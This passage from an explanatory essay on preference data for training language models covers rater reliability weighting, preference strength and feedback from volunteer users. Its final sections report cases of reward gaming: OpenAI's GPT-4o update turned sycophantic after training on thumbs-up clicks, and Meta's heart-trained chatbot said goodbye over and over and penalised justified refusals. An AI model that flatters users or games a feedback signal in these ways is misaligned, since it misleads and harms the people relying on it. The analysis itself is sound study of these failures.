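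Inattention is a third explanation. Random clicking produces a ratio near 1 and an average score near 50, so careless raters will look lenient if most prompts deserve more than 50. But inattention doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. PluriHarms notes that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. The 14 prompts with listed average scores also average about 55 overall. If those are typical, the consistent half of raters averages about 62 and the other half about 49, which is slightly below what they would average if they all clicked at random.

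Asking people to score the same prompts again a few weeks later would settle much of this. It would show whether strict raters give the same scores more reliably, especially on prompts they place in the middle of the scale, where scores can move in either direction. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building such repeats into routine data collection, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their first answer. They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

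### Background barely predicts inconsistency

If inconsistency were common in a recognisable group, developers could adjust their recruitment. The researchers tested for this with a statistical model of 97 PluriHarms raters that included age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological scores. None of these predicted the ratio well. The typical ratio was about 0.87, and being female, for instance, raised it by only 0.04, which could be due to chance. They report the same pattern in PRISM.

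The ratio also varied much more between themes than between people (variances of 0.036 and 0.008), which is another reason not to give each person a single reliability score.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers can't screen for consistency using background characteristics. But the model leaves out how strict each rater is, the one characteristic they found to be strongly related to inconsistency. A developer who removes inconsistent raters could therefore end up with a group that takes a noticeably stricter view of harm, and a demographic check wouldn't reveal the change if the mix of ages, sexes and politics stayed the same.

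### Weighting raters by how often they match the others

Few datasets include repeat answers from the same person to the same question, so most methods for finding reliable raters instead measure how well each person agrees with everyone else. The basic technique comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 proposed a way to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the right answers. The method starts with a guess at the right answer to each item, such as the majority's choice. It then estimates how often each observer matches those guesses, uses these rates to improve the guesses, and repeats the two steps until the guesses stop changing.

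*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies this to preference labels. For each pair of answers, the method infers whether the true preference is A, B or a tie. A rater's reliability is

q = (C_A + C_B + C_tie) / 3

where C_A is the estimated chance that the rater says A when the inferred preference is A, and the other two terms work the same way. The method drops inferred ties and weights the remaining pairs by how far the reliable raters agree. If P is the share of the votes for A, with each vote counted in proportion to its rater's reliability, then

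H = −P·log₂P − (1 − P)·log₂(1 − P)

weight of the pair = ½ · [1 + tanh(1 − H)]

H is 0 for a unanimous pair and 1 for an even split. With equally reliable raters and the formula's scaling constant set to 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split 0.59 and an even split 0.50. Disputed pairs that stay in the data therefore have more than half the weight of unanimous ones. Many are dropped, however, because the share of pairs treated as ties rises from 12% to 29% in MultiPref.

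The paper describes the inferred preference as a statistical summary, not as the one correct answer, but the method still scores people by how often they match it. This has odd effects when tastes differ, as the two-group example of a firm minority and a lukewarm majority shows if each label counts in proportion to how often its rater matches the overall winner. In the first case, A won 55.9% of the labels. The 30% who prefer A match it 98% of the time and the other 70% only 38% of the time, so weighting raises A's share to 69.6%. In the second case, the majority was firmer and A won 37.8%. The minority still picks A 98% of the time, but it now matches the winning answer only 2% of the time, so weighting cuts A's share to 12.7%.

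Weighting by agreement therefore strengthens whichever side is already ahead, and a perfectly consistent person on the losing side can be scored as the least reliable rater. In real data, the groups would agree on many other pairs, such as those with an obviously wrong answer. This would bring their reliability scores closer together and weaken both effects.

The researchers report that the method improved 32 of 36 results across two small language models, three versions of preference training, and two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The table shows one setting, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO on MultiPref. The AlpacaEval 2 figures adjust for answer length.

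| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the pairs raters felt least sure about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weights for agreement only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred preferences only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Inferred preferences and weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from inferring the preferences and dropping the ties. The weights add about one more point and do little by themselves. It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on knowing which raters are reliable. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated everyone who gave the first label on a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The method still helped. They take this as a sign that label positions capture real differences between raters, but a simpler explanation could also be that removing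 heavily disputed pairs helps regardless of who labelled them.

Both benchmarks use new prompts and an AI judge, so labelling mistakes in the training data don't carry over to them. But a single judge applies only one set of preferences, so these win rates could go up even if the method made the model worse for a minority of users.

### Estimating reliability from a rater's profile

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use the version of the Bradley–Terry formula that includes a rater's reliability β, but calculate β from the rater's profile:

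β(x) = x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γ₃₈x₃₈

The x's describe the rater, including age group, country, education and experience with chatbots. Training estimates the γ's together with the scores. Raters with the same profile get the same β, which the researchers call rationality. A label for A now pulls on the score gap g with a strength of β·(1 − σ(βg)). At a gap of zero this is β/2, so a label from someone with a β of 3 initially pulls three times as hard as one from someone with a β of 1.

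They fitted this to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. Being aged 55 to 64 raised β by 0.28 over the baseline age group, being somewhat familiar with language models raised it by 0.20, and living in the United States raised it by 0.16. Speaking fluent English added less than 0.01. The confidence intervals are very narrow, but they were calculated as if every comparison were independent. Someone who scores four answers produces six comparisons, so the true uncertainty must be larger.

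These results need not conflict with the finding that background barely predicts inconsistency, even in PRISM, because the two studies measure different things. The inconsistency ratio compares people with themselves, while β measures how closely their choices follow one set of scores fitted to everyone. If the tastes of people aged 55 to 64 are closer to those shared scores, they will look more rational without being more consistent.

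In the two-group example, suppose the model knows which group each rater belongs to and fixes the majority's β at 1. The best fit then scores B above A by 0.5 and gives the minority a β of −8. With a negative β, the model counts each of the minority's votes for A as evidence for B. If the minority's β is fixed at 1 instead, A leads by 4 and the majority's β is negative. The labels are the same in both fits, so the winner depends on which group the developer treats as the standard. If the groups agreed on plenty of other pairs, both β values would probably stay positive, but the group with unusual tastes would still get the lower one. Liu, Lu and Sun interpret negative values as a sign of non-expert or even adversarial raters.

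They didn't compare their reward model with an unweighted one, so they don't show whether the weighting helps. They tested a more cautious way to choose among many candidate answers, using the low end of each score's confidence interval instead of the score itself. This did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, usually by a small margin. The judge was a separate reward model that wasn't trained on the PRISM raters' feedback in this experiment, but it too gives each answer one score for everybody.

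### Keeping only the clearest pairs

Instead of weighting people, a developer can select pairs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, train a first reward model on all the data, calculate

preference difference = |r(A) − r(B)|

for each pair, and train a second model only on pairs with large values. Their argument starts from the fact that most pairs have a single label. If 60% of people would choose A, the ideal loss gives 60% of the weight to A and 40% to B, but one label for A puts all of the weight on A. They express the average squared error that results as

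[Var(p) + (E(p) − 1)²] × E(g²)

where p is the chance that people prefer the favoured answer and g is the score gap. The first factor shrinks when p is high and similar across pairs, so they recommend data with large and consistent differences.

Multiplying the two averages treats p and g as unrelated, but p is calculated from g. For a single pair, the squared error is (1 − p)²·g², with p = σ(g). This is zero at a gap of zero, because the model then scores both answers equally and the loss is the same whichever one the rater picks. It is highest at a gap of about 1.3 and small again by 4. So the mathematics supports keeping pairs with very large gaps, but it doesn't show that near-ties are the most harmful to include.

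There is some evidence that the gaps track how clear a choice is. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from Anthropic's dataset 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40%. Among the fifth with the largest gaps, it did so on more than half and matched the human label 83% of the time. They report that, for three open models, filtering improved both the reward models and the assistants trained with them, despite leaving less training data.

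The test data in this study shares the raters' bias, because it consists of 1,000 held-out examples from the same Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compares each new answer with the one the dataset's raters chose. One measure, calibrated accuracy, is the accuracy predicted from a reward model's own score gaps, so a model can do better on it just by becoming more confident.

A large gap means that the first model, which learned from all the raters, strongly favours one answer, not that individual raters felt strongly. When two groups want opposite things, the gap can be small even if one group is almost certain, as in the first case of the two-group example. The filter would remove such pairs first, and the model's use of bullet points would then depend on what it learned from data on other subjects.

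### When there is a right answer

The case for weighting is strongest when people make mistakes they would want corrected. A person who gives a chatbot 47 points for repeating the question has probably not read the answer, so giving that score less weight doesn't disregard anyone's values.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies mistakes that many people make in the same direction. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A method based on agreement would reward the people who get this question wrong.

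Their solution sets β separately for each comparison:

β = σ(k · (θ − D))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is the value of D above which the label loses most of its weight, and k controls how sharply the weight drops. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with a 90% chance of being biased gets a β of 0.02, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.98. The weight depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, so if a person avoids the trap in the Linda problem, their label keeps nearly full weight no matter how many others fall into it.

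The researchers tested this on two sets of questions designed to provoke such errors, one of 205 and the other of about 30,000. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. A model trained the ordinary way learned the bias, while one trained with the adjusted version chose the unbiased answer significantly more often and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The researchers could check the results against the correct answers, so the bias in the labels didn't carry over into the test.

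PluriHarms has no such answer key to show whether a question about finding weaknesses in an app deserves 30 or 70, and the stricter raters aren't right just because their scores within a theme are closer together. If reliability is related to opinion, as it seems to be in PluriHarms, weighting by reliability changes whose opinion the model learns. Developers can check this before training by measuring reliability on repeated items or questions with known answers, then comparing how reliable and unreliable raters score contested items. If the scores differ, developers could apply the weights separately among strict and lenient raters, keeping each group's total weight unchanged. This would reduce the influence of careless labels without making the model stricter.

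## Recording how strongly a rater feels: graded scales and indirect signals

Weighting raters by reliability doesn't capture how much an answer matters to them. To capture that, a developer can ask raters to score answers instead of choosing between them, which can change the winning answer.

Suppose seven people score answer A one point above answer B, and three people score B four points above A. A majority vote favours A, and so does training on one comparison per person, because A gets 70% of the labels and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward 0.85 higher than B's. But B's average score is half a point higher, because the three people who prefer B give it 12 extra points in total, while the seven who prefer A give it 7.

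That result is fair only if a point means the same thing to all ten people. The three may just use bigger numbers for the same strength of feeling. A common correction is to standardize, which means dividing each person's scores by a measure of how much they usually vary. Suppose the seven usually separate two answers by one point. If the three usually separate them by four, everyone's gap becomes 1 and A leads by 0.4. If the three usually separate them by two, A leads by only 0.1. If the three also usually separate them by one, nothing changes and B still wins.

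Standardizing keeps track of which answers matter most to each person, but it discards differences between people in how much they care overall. If the colleague with the screen reader gives every comparison a gap of four because the layout matters so much to her, standardizing shrinks her gaps to the size of everyone else's. It also needs many scores from each person. If someone has scored only two answers, any gap between them becomes the same standard size, so averaging counts that person's preference as one vote.

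### Adding strength to the loss

Developers have also tried building strength into the Bradley–Terry loss. Meta did this in 2023 for Llama 2, a family of language models. Its raters marked how much better the chosen answer was, and the company subtracted a margin, m, that was larger for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Without a margin, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. With a margin of 3, the loss doesn't fall to 0.69 until the chosen answer is three points ahead, so training pushes the scores apart for longer.

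This gives strong preferences only limited extra influence. When the scores are equal, a label without a margin pulls with a strength of 0.5, and no margin can raise that above 1. In the example, a margin of 3 for the strong preferences and 0 for the slight ones would cut A's lead from 0.85 to 0.35. Even an enormous margin wouldn't make B win, because three labels with a strength of 1 can't outweigh seven with a strength of 0.5. For their choice to win on a single pair, the people with strong preferences would have to supply more than a third of the labels.

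Multiplying each label's loss by the strength of the preference has no such limit. NVIDIA's researchers tried this in 2024 with HelpSteer2. In the example, B leads by 0.54 when strong preferences have a weight of 4 and slight ones have a weight of 1.

| What training uses | Winner | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice only | A | no fixed limit |
| One comparison per person | A | 0.85 |
| Comparisons, with a margin of 3 for strong preferences | A | 0.35 |
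| Comparisons, weighted by strength | B | 0.54 |
| Average scores | B | 0.50 |
| Average scores, standardized (if each person's gaps are always this size) | A | 0.40 |

(The leads are in different units, so only the winners are comparable across all the rows.)

Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 in 2024 because it helped less as the data grew. Public datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference still record how strongly raters felt, but the companies behind the leading assistants publish little about whether they train on that information.

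### Does keeping the grades help?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared several ways of turning graded ratings into training data. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers came from an uncensored language model, and all the prompts concerned gender. Raters gave different scores in about 85% of cases.

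The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, by DPO. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. (On a sample of 50 answers, its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time.)

| Handling of disagreement | Ratings available for training | Change in toxicity |
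|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than keeping only the most common one. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is meaningful and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But keeping every rating also provided about three times as many examples, and requiring unanimity left very few. The middle column is calculated from the study's totals, since the paper doesn't report the size of each training set.

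Averaging and majority voting are a fairer comparison, because both start from the same 1,761 answers. Averaging reduced toxicity 45% more, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain all of the difference. However, majority voting suited this dataset badly, because with about three raters per answer and five possible ratings, there is often no majority. If three people choose "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", the method picks one at random. This may be why voting did hardly better than using a single rater.

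The researchers also converted the ratings to coarser scales. The five-point version reduced toxicity by 0.242, the three-point version by 0.225 and the binary version by 0.198, so the five-point reduction was 22% larger than the binary one. The binary version left out every neutral rating, so its smaller size may again have contributed to the difference.

None of these versions gave strong feelings extra weight. DPO uses only which of two answers has the better rating and ignores the distance between them. A finer scale does separate more answers, because one rated "agree" and one rated "strongly agree" form a usable pair on a five-point scale but tie on a binary one.

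Lower toxicity doesn't measure representation either, because GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to every answer, and a model could probably do well by refusing to discuss gender. To test whether keeping every rating serves minorities better, researchers would have to check how well each model's answers suit the people whom the majority outvoted. The study's comparison of demographic groups comes a little closer. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. Who rates the answers clearly affects the model, but each of these models learned from only one group, so the result doesn't show how much influence either group would have in a mixed dataset.

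### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that plain comparisons are the wrong kind of data for choosing between models. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved that comparisons can't always identify the best answer for a group, but Whitfill and Slocum's argument applies even to a single person.

Imagine two models that differ on two prompts. The first model corrects a dangerous error on a medical prompt, and the second writes a more polished answer to the other prompt. Anna and Ben both prefer the first model's answer to the medical prompt and the second model's answer to the other. But Anna cares more about the medical error, so she prefers the first model overall, while Ben cares more about the polish and prefers the second. Because their comparisons are identical, any training method that uses only comparisons will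 select the same model for both, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

Prompts do conflict during training. In one DPO run, the loss on 27 of 100 held-out examples rose from its starting value even though the overall loss fell. Whitfill and Slocum argue that repeating each comparison wouldn't show how strongly raters feel, because people reject an obvious spelling mistake about as reliably as dangerous medical advice.

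Their alternative is to ask how much a rater would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. If the amount is w, training minimises

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

so one improvement worth $5 counts as much as five worth $1. When several people judge the same pair, the best-fitting gap is the average of their amounts, which is the rule that made B win in the first example.

Five labelers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dataset. They reported that this took 6–10% longer than making plain choices. A pair comparing a full answer about data structures with "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, received a value of 6.34, while a pair of reasonable explanations of the term "nuclear family" received 0.13. This difference is encouraging, but the first choice is also far more obvious, so examples like these don't separate intensity from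 certainty.

The best evidence comes from a small experiment in which labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts. They gave a choice and a dollar amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on the choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the amounts led to an acceptable model 92% of the time and the choices 33%. (Both models could be acceptable if the labeler was indifferent.) The amounts and the overall preference came from the same person, so the result shows that people can express which of their own preferences matter more, and it doesn't depend on a dollar meaning the same to different people.

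With real training data, the gains were modest. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the amounts produced the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for ordinary DPO. Weighting each case by its amount widened the difference to 56.7% against 52.8%. The new model did worse where answers differed only in style (55.6% against 66.7%), a loss the method is meant to accept in exchange for gains elsewhere. On Arena-Hard, it won only 5.9% of comparisons with GPT-4, compared with 3.8% for DPO. In a simulation where the labels gave the exact difference in value, the average reward was 50% higher than with DPO. Perfect information about strength would evidently help a lot, but people's stated amounts are much noisier.

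Whitfill and Slocum say in a footnote that they want to satisfy only the developer's preferences, not combine those of different people. To calibrate the labelers, they suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all of a person's values by a constant leaves that person's preferences unchanged. The theorem holds for each person separately, but rescaling ten people's amounts by ten different constants can change which answer wins, as it did with answers A and B. Leaving the amounts alone isn't neutral either, because $5 is a bigger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one.

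### Signals of strength that nobody has to state

Raters may also reveal how strongly they feel without being asked. For example, people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, although some people are quick at everything. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use such signals without relying on their exact size. The method groups comparisons, for example by rater, ranks those in each group from the strongest signal to the weakest, and trains the reward model to reproduce the rankings.

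The probability of a ranking comes from picking the comparisons one at a time. At each step, the chance of picking a particular comparison is

e^(its score gap) / (the sum of e^(score gap) over everything not yet picked)

Every ranking ends with a dummy item whose gap is fixed at zero, so the loss also rises whenever the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. If a rater chose quickly on one pair and slowly on another, the loss is 0.72 when the reward model gives them gaps of 2 and 1, respectively, and 1.53 when the gaps are swapped. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases. When a group contains only one comparison, the new loss reduces to the ordinary one.

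With simulated response times, the method needed only 61–83% of the data to match ordinary training. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried three real signals from MultiPref and measured the results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Response time didn't help, possibly because it included the time raters spent explaining their choices. Using each rater's own label of "slight" or "clear" improved the score by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four raters improved it by 3.0 points.

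Agreement among raters doesn't measure how strongly they feel, though. The method ranks pairs with unanimous raters above pairs with a dissenter, so a minority that strongly wants something different lowers a pair's ranking just as much as one that barely minds. The signal's success suggests that it helps to know which choices are clear to most people, but provides little evidence about whether it helps to know who cares most. The self-reported labels come closer to measuring that, and they made hardly any difference. Even a better signal would have missed whether one person feels more strongly than another across the board, because ranking within each rater, like standardizing, removes that difference.

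### Does a 4 mean the same thing from everyone?

The main objection to counting intensity is that people use scales differently. If one group chooses the ends of a scale more often, averaging gives that group extra influence, whether or not its members care more.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, looked for such habits in the European Social Survey. They mainly compared the values of 50,116 people in 30 countries with the answers of ten language models. As a check, they added an imaginary model that always chooses the midpoint. On a five-point question, a person's similarity score with this model is 0.8 if they answer 2 or 4, and 0.6 if they answer 1 or 5. A group that gives more extreme answers therefore has a lower average similarity score.

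Social groups did differ in this way, though not by enough to explain the study's main findings. Wightman and colleagues argue that any systematic difference must reflect response style, because the midpoint model has no views of its own. But strong conviction produces the same data as a preference for the ends of the scale. For instance, one survey question is whether gay couples should have the same right to adopt as straight couples, and a person who cares deeply about this has a good reason to choose "agree strongly". The researchers themselves list the importance of the issue among the possible causes of extreme answers.

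Ratings of harm also differ between groups of raters. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings from 630 people on about 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts. Raters used a scale from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe) to score how harmful each image was to them personally and how harmful it might be to others.

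| Group | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black raters | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White raters | 0.77 | 1.15 |

A habit of picking higher numbers probably doesn't explain the whole gap in personal harm. If it did, the difference between women and men should be similar for both questions. But it falls from 0.23 for personal harm to 0.09 when raters guess how others would react, and the difference between Black and White raters falls from 0.43 to 0.20. The test is imperfect, because people may give similar answers when they have to guess.

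The steps on a scale can also vary in meaning. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used the same type of image ratings to test whether a higher score from a group corresponds to a more severe problem. For each score from 0 to 4, they calculated the share of images with that score that trained experts considered unsafe. The share should rise with every step, but among East Asian raters it didn't rise consistently between 1 and 3. Averaging the scores would count the move from 1 to 3 as two full points of harm, even though a developer could learn little from it about what the experts would think.

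Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters did worst on this measure when the experts were the reference, and groups of Black raters did worst when the other ordinary raters were. In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments, the scores of people who considered religion important tracked the general view of toxicity less closely. The groups that did worst might give scores just as meaningful as anyone else's, but based on a different view of what is harmful. Any attempt to correct for scale use by comparing groups with a reference will therefore favour groups whose opinions match the reference. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measure to exclude anyone, and suggest examining the items on which a group's scores depart from the reference.

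Comparing two answers scored by the same person avoids part of the problem, because that person's general tendency to give high scores cancels out. Averaging separate ratings doesn't reliably remove this tendency. In the study by Ali and colleagues, each answer had only about three raters, and the odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women, so an answer could look less toxic than another partly because more men happened to rate it.

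### When exaggerating pays

When strength counts, raters also have a reason to overstate it. In the first example, B wins on average scores. If two of the seven people who prefer A score it four points ahead instead of one, A leads by 0.1. If all seven do so, A leads by 1.6. A scale with a maximum limits how much one rater can shift the result. If raters can instead name any amount of money, one rater who claims that B is worth $100 more could overrule 99 people who would each pay $1 more for A.

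Indirect signals offer some protection only while raters are unaware of them. Anyone who knows that fast choices count for more can click faster.

Whitfill and Slocum's labelers didn't have to pay the amounts they stated, so they could exaggerate for free. The researchers suggest trying a fixed budget in future work. A rater who overstated one preference would then have less left for the others, which encourages people to set honest priorities, although they might still save their money for close contests. But equal budgets also give everyone the same total influence, so the colleague with the screen reader would again count for no more than someone who barely notices the format. Giving her a larger budget would require evidence of her needs from outside her ratings.

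## ChatGPT's thumbs-up data: learning from the users who choose to respond

Paid raters judge whatever a project assigns them, but chatbot users choose whether and when to rate responses, and most never do. In April 2025, OpenAI used these voluntary ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users.

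OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest official account. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear. During training, several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the company decides how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

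Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but three points lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.6 points. If it has 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, that 0.2-point lead multiplies the odds of flattery by about 55.

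OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares results from people given different versions. Judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, the users seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model based on the users' response. After the release, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

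### Whose clicks were they?

Neither of OpenAI's two posts about the episode shows who clicked. The people who enjoyed flattery may have clicked far more often than everyone else, or users of all kinds may have clicked at similar rates and preferred agreeable answers. In the first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That explanation doesn't require a minority of users to have dominated the feedback, since the same person can enjoy a compliment today and trust the chatbot less next month.

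In November 2025, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with over 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company tested several versions, and that users preferred the answers of one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going. After the release, OpenAI's staff concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

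The figure on daily returns covers everyone in the test, including people who never rate responses. If HH brought more of them back, it may have appealed to many people besides those who rate. But a small group that became very attached to HH could also have raised the average, and the article doesn't break the figure down.

The same article reports that OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH and complained immediately. One mocked it by asking about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got the reply that the idea had potential. Thumbs-up clicks had pushed the model towards flattery, and public complaints helped to reverse that within days. Some of the complainers may have clicked thumbs-up on the first few compliments. Even so, it is hard to argue that training gave the loudest users the model they wanted.

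GPT-4o also had devoted fans. Fortune (2026) reports that they had once saved the model from retirement, and that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. The earlier reprieve looks like a case of a committed minority getting its way, but it affected which models OpenAI offered rather than what any model learned.

In June 2026 the New York attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Those documents might eventually show how the clicks were distributed. For now, the ChatGPT case is good evidence that thumbs-up data can favour agreeable answers. That could happen even if every user clicked equally often, so the case isn't evidence that an intense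 minority dominated.

### How a tenth of the users can supply most of the labels

A minority could easily dominate this kind of data, though. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, and 100 of them care strongly about some feature of its answers. Those 100 respond 20% of the time, and the other 900 respond 1% of the time. If everyone has one chance to respond, the 100 give 20 labels and the 900 give 9, so a tenth of the users supply 69% of the labels.

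When everyone labelled equally often, a 10% minority that always picked its favourite could win only if the majority picked its own favourite less than 55.6% of the time. Here the minority wins even if the other 900 users always pick theirs. A group that responds twenty times as often as everyone else supplies more than half of the labels if it makes up more than about 4.8% of users. Collecting more data doesn't help, because with a million users and the same response rates, the minority would still supply 69% of the labels.

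In this example, the people who care more also respond more, so intensity affects the result by changing who responds. The numbers would be the same if the 100 people responded out of habit instead of because they cared more.

Selection can also favor certain moments rather than certain people. Suppose all 1,000 users have the same temperament, and each clicks only when an answer delights or infuriates them. Strong reactions will be overrepresented even though no group of users is. Similarly, people are more likely to write product reviews after a very good or very bad experience, so the reviews contain too many extreme opinions even though many of the reviewers are ordinary customers.

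Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that Meta's users put a heart on about 0.1% of its chatbot's messages. For commercial systems more generally, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) put the response rate at 0.5% to 5% of interactions in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, citing an earlier publication that Morandi co-wrote. They add that most clicks come from very satisfied or very dissatisfied users, and far more often from the dissatisfied.

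These rates are per message, so they don't show how many people respond. If 0.1% of messages get a heart, the hearts could come from nearly all users, each giving one rarely, or from 1% of users who put a heart on every tenth message. OpenAI's posts don't give a rate per message or per user.

Feedback that consists mostly of complaints can still train a model to flatter. If people mostly click when an answer annoys them, a model can improve its ratings by never annoying anyone, and agreeing with the user is an easy way to do that.

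### Meta's training on hearts

Han and colleagues describe the most detailed published case of training on voluntary clicks from a product in wide use. People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message and choose a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. The researchers picked this signal partly because it went with staying. New users who gave hearts were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later, and the link was stronger than for thumbs-up. (They controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already like a chatbot will both give hearts and come back, so the link doesn't show that earning hearts keeps anyone.)

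They then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. About 100,000 of the examples had a heart. The rest counted as negatives, including those where the user was happy but didn't press anything.

Counting silence this way can give more influence to people who give hearts freely, whether they love the chatbot or just use emojis often. Suppose 5% of users put a heart on 2% of cheerful messages and on no plain ones, while the other 95% prefer plain messages and never give hearts. Cheerful messages then get hearts 0.1% of the time and plain ones never do. The reward model scores cheerful messages higher even though most users prefer plain ones, because those users contribute the same zeros whatever they read.

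The hearts were also concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. People often gave them at the end of a chat to say goodbye.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3) and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

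| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,280 for the aggressive version. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, but the test assigned users to versions, not individual prompts. If a few keen users gave many of the hearts, the real uncertainty is larger.

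The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also learned to say goodbye, because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, then did so again in each of the next few turns. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The reward model also penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers left the data unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

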